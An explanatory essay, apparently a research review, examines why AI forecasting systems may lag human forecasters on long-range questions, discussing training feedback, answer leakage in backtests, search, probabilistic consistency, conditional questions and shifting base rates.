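Developers train models on questions with known answers, and most of those questions resolve quickly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a set of 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. Within those 19 months, a developer can ask a one-month question in any of the first 18 and still have the answer by the end. A one-year question has to be asked in the first 7 months, and a two-year question would not resolve in time.

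Even a dataset with long-range questions might not teach long-range forecasting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model trained on questions in random order may learn who won an election before it has to forecast the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but by the time the model reaches an event in December, it has already learned about events up to November, so it practices a one-month forecast even on a question written in January.

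If scarce feedback is the cause, training should improve a model's short-range forecasts more than its long-range ones. A developer could check this by scoring the model's forecasts at several lead times, before and after training.

Models may need less graded practice at long range than this suggests. Their training data describes wars, treaties and inventions that unfolded over decades, so they have learned something about how slowly such things move. Some of what they learn from short-range questions, such as avoiding overconfidence, could also apply to long-range ones.

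People also get little feedback on long-range forecasts. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Scarce feedback would favor people only if they transfer their short-range skill to distant questions better than models do.

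### Tests on past events can give away the answer

Researchers can avoid waiting for distant questions to resolve by backtesting, which means giving a model only the information available at some past date and asking it to predict what happened next. But the outcome may already be in the model's training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a Federal Reserve statement from 2021. A model could infer from the statement that inflation was about to rise, or it could recall from its training data that inflation did rise.

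Researchers can test short-range forecasts on events that happened after a model's training ended. A clean five-year test would need a model whose training ended five years ago, before any of today's leading models existed. A partial solution is to train a series of models, each on text up to a later date, as *Reading or Remembering?* does for its own tests. Researchers could test those models fairly on long-range questions, but the results might not apply to the much stronger models that the best bots use.

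The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and Goel's team imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model can deduce from a 2025 test date that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have been confirmed yet. The reverse happens with questions like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" It appeared in a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024, and only a Yes could have resolved it that early.

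Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. In Tao and colleagues' dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved. Questions with distant deadlines are the most affected, because many of them could have resolved in only one direction by the time of the test.

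Search engines leak answers too. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize, although the Nobel committee did not announce it until October. Other leaks are harder to filter out. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results heavily about American politics, although the date only became associated with politics in 2021.

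These leaks make models look better than they are, so they can hide a weakness at long range but can't explain it. If bots matched people on ten-year questions in a backtest, the result would be weak evidence unless the researchers had ruled out each kind of leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers list the leaks that remain in their tests. Human forecasters can't take a fair backtest either, since they also remember what happened.

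### Less for a search to find

Reading quickly and widely helps a bot less when nobody has yet published anything close to the answer. If this explains a weakness at long range, search should improve models' forecasts less the further away the event is.

Lee and colleagues' results fit that prediction. The table shows the average gain from search across their ten models, measured by the skill score that compares each model's error with the market's.

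| Share of the market's life that had passed | Average gain in skill score from search |
|---|---|
| 1% | +0.06 |
| 25% | +0.20 |
| 50% | +0.23 |
| 75% | +0.34 |
| 99% | +1.18 |

The skill score exaggerates the increase but probably doesn't account for all of it. If the market's Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.05, search improved the models' Brier scores by about 0.012 at the start and 0.059 near the close, which is still about five times as much.

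Leaked answers probably don't explain the pattern, even though this was a backtest with date-limited search. A leak should help most at the start, when the model is missing the most information, but search helped least then.

News can also make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles improved forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. Models gave too much weight to recent events, treated rumors as fact, or replaced the question's exact definition with a related one. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's skill score at the start of a market was +0.125 without search and +0.085 with it. A burst of news about a dispute may be far more useful for forecasting next week than for forecasting 2030, when it may be almost irrelevant, so a model that overreacts to it could do more damage to a distant forecast.

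But the same models did best against the market at the start, even though search helped them least then. The market may have been easier to beat early on. Whatever the date, models did best on markets priced between 40% and 60%, where a forecaster with a little extra information can easily beat the price. Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.301 on those markets and −0.692 on markets priced above 90% or below 10%. If early prices were more often near 50%, the market's uncertainty could explain some of what looks like an effect of lead time. The markets were also open for a median of only 89 days.

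Researchers sometimes measure how far events fall from the end of a model's training rather than from the date of the forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) examines how accuracy varies with this distance, using 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An event tomorrow can fall a year after training ended, and a search can supply information about that year but not about the years still to come. A decline in accuracy after training ends therefore shows that a model needs fresh information, not how well it forecasts distant events.

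People also lose the help of recent news on long-range questions. This hurts bots more than people only if the bots' advantage comes more from reading quickly and widely than from judgment.

### Chains of linked events

A distant outcome often depends on several earlier ones. To join the European Union by 2036, for example, a country might have to apply, finish negotiations and win the approval of every member. If each step has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A forecaster who puts each step at 70% gets 34%. Small errors therefore compound across the steps, and a model that estimates the steps separately may also produce estimates that contradict each other.

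Researchers can test forecasts for contradictions without waiting for an outcome. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) is named after the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at prices matching their own stated probabilities. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance to each of two outcomes that can't both happen might pay 60 cents for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins. They would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1.

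In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to questions due to resolve by or in 2028. They wrote 300 sets of linked questions for each rule and asked GPT-4o every question separately. A set failed if GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other at least as badly as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

| Rule | Share of sets that failed |
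|---|---|
| If A guarantees B, A can't be more likely than B | 7% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 37% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 49% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 66% |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 65% |

GPT-4o did worst on the chains, the rules that matter most for distant outcomes. But another model, o1-mini, failed about as often on questions that resolved by August 2024, so models contradict themselves at short range too. Depending on the dataset, o1-mini broke the rule about opposites in 52% to 58% of sets and the rule for two linked events in 41% to 66%. Nobody appears to have asked one model the same linked questions at several lead times.

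Newer models still make inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on ForecastBench questions. When it forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average squared error in their total was 0.047, equivalent to a miss of about 22 percentage points. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This removed 89% of that error and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

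Most of the improvement probably came from the extra reasoning. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on the same question improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Mathematically adjusting the forecasts to make them consistent removed every contradiction but improved accuracy by only 2.8%. Contradictions therefore seem to be more a symptom of poor forecasts than a major cause of them, at least on these questions, which had all resolved within about six months. Consistency also doesn't make forecasts useful, since someone who answers 50% to everything never breaks the rule about opposites.

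Developers should be able to avoid many contradictions simply by having a bot estimate all the steps of a chain together, though its probabilities could still be wrong. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that when they asked related questions in separate chats, models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, in one of 30.

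De Neufville counts mistakes with probability among bots' more fundamental flaws, but notes that human forecasters make them too. These mistakes would give humans an advantage only if people were more consistent than models, and none of these studies compared their consistency.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

The later steps of a chain require conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Metaculus' *2026 US Midterm Elections* has several that run until January 2029. In one, the forecast probability that Congress will limit the president's war powers is 50% if Democrats control Congress, 17% if the parties split it and 5% if Republicans control it.

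If those three election results had chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, the overall probability would be about 28%. A model that ignored the condition might forecast 28% each time. If Democrats won and the right forecast was 50%, the model would lose an average of 11 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale to someone who had accounted for the condition.

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, reports that the models seemed not to have fully understood the idea of a condition. The experts he talked to expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person. The institute expected a better measurement within a few months.

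This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, but the models are about a year old. A weakness with conditions is also different from a weakness at long range, because a short-range question can have a condition, and a forecaster can give a single probability for a distant event without working through the steps.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, whether people or models make them. After an election, nobody can find out what a different Congress would have done. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show that the condition causes the outcome. Alexander's example is the chance of a bad economy if Democrats win an election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue, so a high probability wouldn't mean that electing them harms the economy. FutureSearch offers separate tools for conditional and causal questions. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*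 recommends the causal tool when the user controls the condition, such as how much to spend on a project.

The institute plans to avoid these problems by using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times. They can then compare a model's forecasts on ordinary, conditional and causal questions with how often each outcome occurred. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but Alexander argues that the differences between the three types of question might be similar in both.

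Researchers could use the same method to get long-range results without waiting years. They could ask people and models about outcomes 10 turns and 100 turns ahead and see whether the gap grew with distance.

### When the past stops being a good guide

A forecaster who relies on base rates does well as long as the future resembles the past. An outdated rate causes larger errors on more distant questions. Suppose an event's yearly chance has risen from 5% to 20%. A forecaster who still uses the old rate will be about 1 percentage point too low on a one-month question and 15 points too low on a one-year question.

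| Lead time | Forecast from the old rate | Correct forecast | Average loss from using the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.3 points |
| 1 year | 5% | 20% | 14 points |
| 5 years | 23% | 67% | 45 points |

The mistake is the same in each row, but the penalty is about 35 times as large at five years as at one month. If people detected such changes and models didn't, people would forecast better on long-range questions while the two looked equal on short-range ones. This could produce the reported split even if both were equally good at reading the news.

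Forecasts of AI progress are an obvious place to look for this mistake, because the field has changed so quickly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alexander cites this as one of many forecasts that underestimated AI's progress.

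When an event happens, a 5% forecast scores 230 points lower than a 50% forecast, but people and AI made the same forecast, so neither gained on the other. The deadline was also only about six months away. This was therefore a shared error at fairly short range, and one surprise could be bad luck.

Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, as both groups did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, although some experts told him they saw no special problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* partly supports those experts. The median forecast was about right for two benchmarks, RE-Bench (research engineering) and FrontierMath (mathematics), and fairly close for two others. But it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI thought this was partly because forecasters hadn't extended the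 existing trend, which is the mistake this explanation predicts.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, human experts and superforecasters also revised their forecasts of AI's impact upward, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One upward revision is no sign of bias, since new information has to move a forecast either up or down, but repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly.

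Models may depend on the past more than people do. De Neufville, who sees the use of base rates as their main strength, says they lack the unspoken knowledge of how things tend to go that people gain from experience, though he now believes this kind of judgment matters less than he once thought. Relying on the past is also often wise. In the tournament, individual people failed to beat the rule of predicting no change, so a model that followed the rule might have beaten many of them.

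To test the explanation, researchers would need questions on which a trend might break, chosen before anyone knew whether it would. If they chose afterwards, they would find only the cases where cautious forecasts had been wrong.

### Experts, Metaculus and AI on the same political questions

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has published forecasts that could eventually help answer this question. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the Metaculus community's probabilities alongside the probabilities and reasoning of three AI systems, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Readers can sort the questions by how far into the future they extend. For six events, the set also includes forecasts from political scientists, 568 of whom took part in the survey that the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) describes.

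The forecasts come from different dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecasts in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mantic | June 16 |
| Preseen | July 8 and 21 |
| FutureSearch | July 7–27 |
| Political scientists | July 10–27 |
| Metaculus community | August 11 |

The eight weeks between Mantic's forecasts and the Metaculus snapshot can alone create disagreement, especially on near questions. Suppose that on June 16 an event has a 30% chance of happening within 180 days, with a constant daily risk. If it hasn't happened by August 11, the chance that it will happen by the original deadline is 22%. For an event with a 30% chance over 900 days, the chance is still 28%. Two perfect forecasters, one forecasting on each date, would appear to disagree by 8 points on the first question and 2 points on the second. Anyone comparing the published probabilities by range would have to correct for this before concluding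 that people and AI forecast near or distant events differently.

How close an AI system is to the experts may also depend on the choice of expert forecast, because Bright Line Watch provides both the political scientists' median answers and a version adjusted for pessimism.

Disagreement alone is not evidence of who is right, and few of the relevant outcomes can be known yet. When Bright Line Watch last checked the questions' status, on August 19, only about nine weeks had passed since Mantic's forecasts, so the set had no results at long lead times. The first distant questions to resolve will also be a skewed sample, mostly of events that happened.

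The comparison with experts covers only six shared events, so it will remain small even after every question has resolved. If three of those events were near and three distant, and scores varied by 30 points per question, as they did for some individual forecasters in FutureEval, a researcher could reliably detect a change in the gap between AI and experts only if the gap differed by about 70 points or more between near and distant events.
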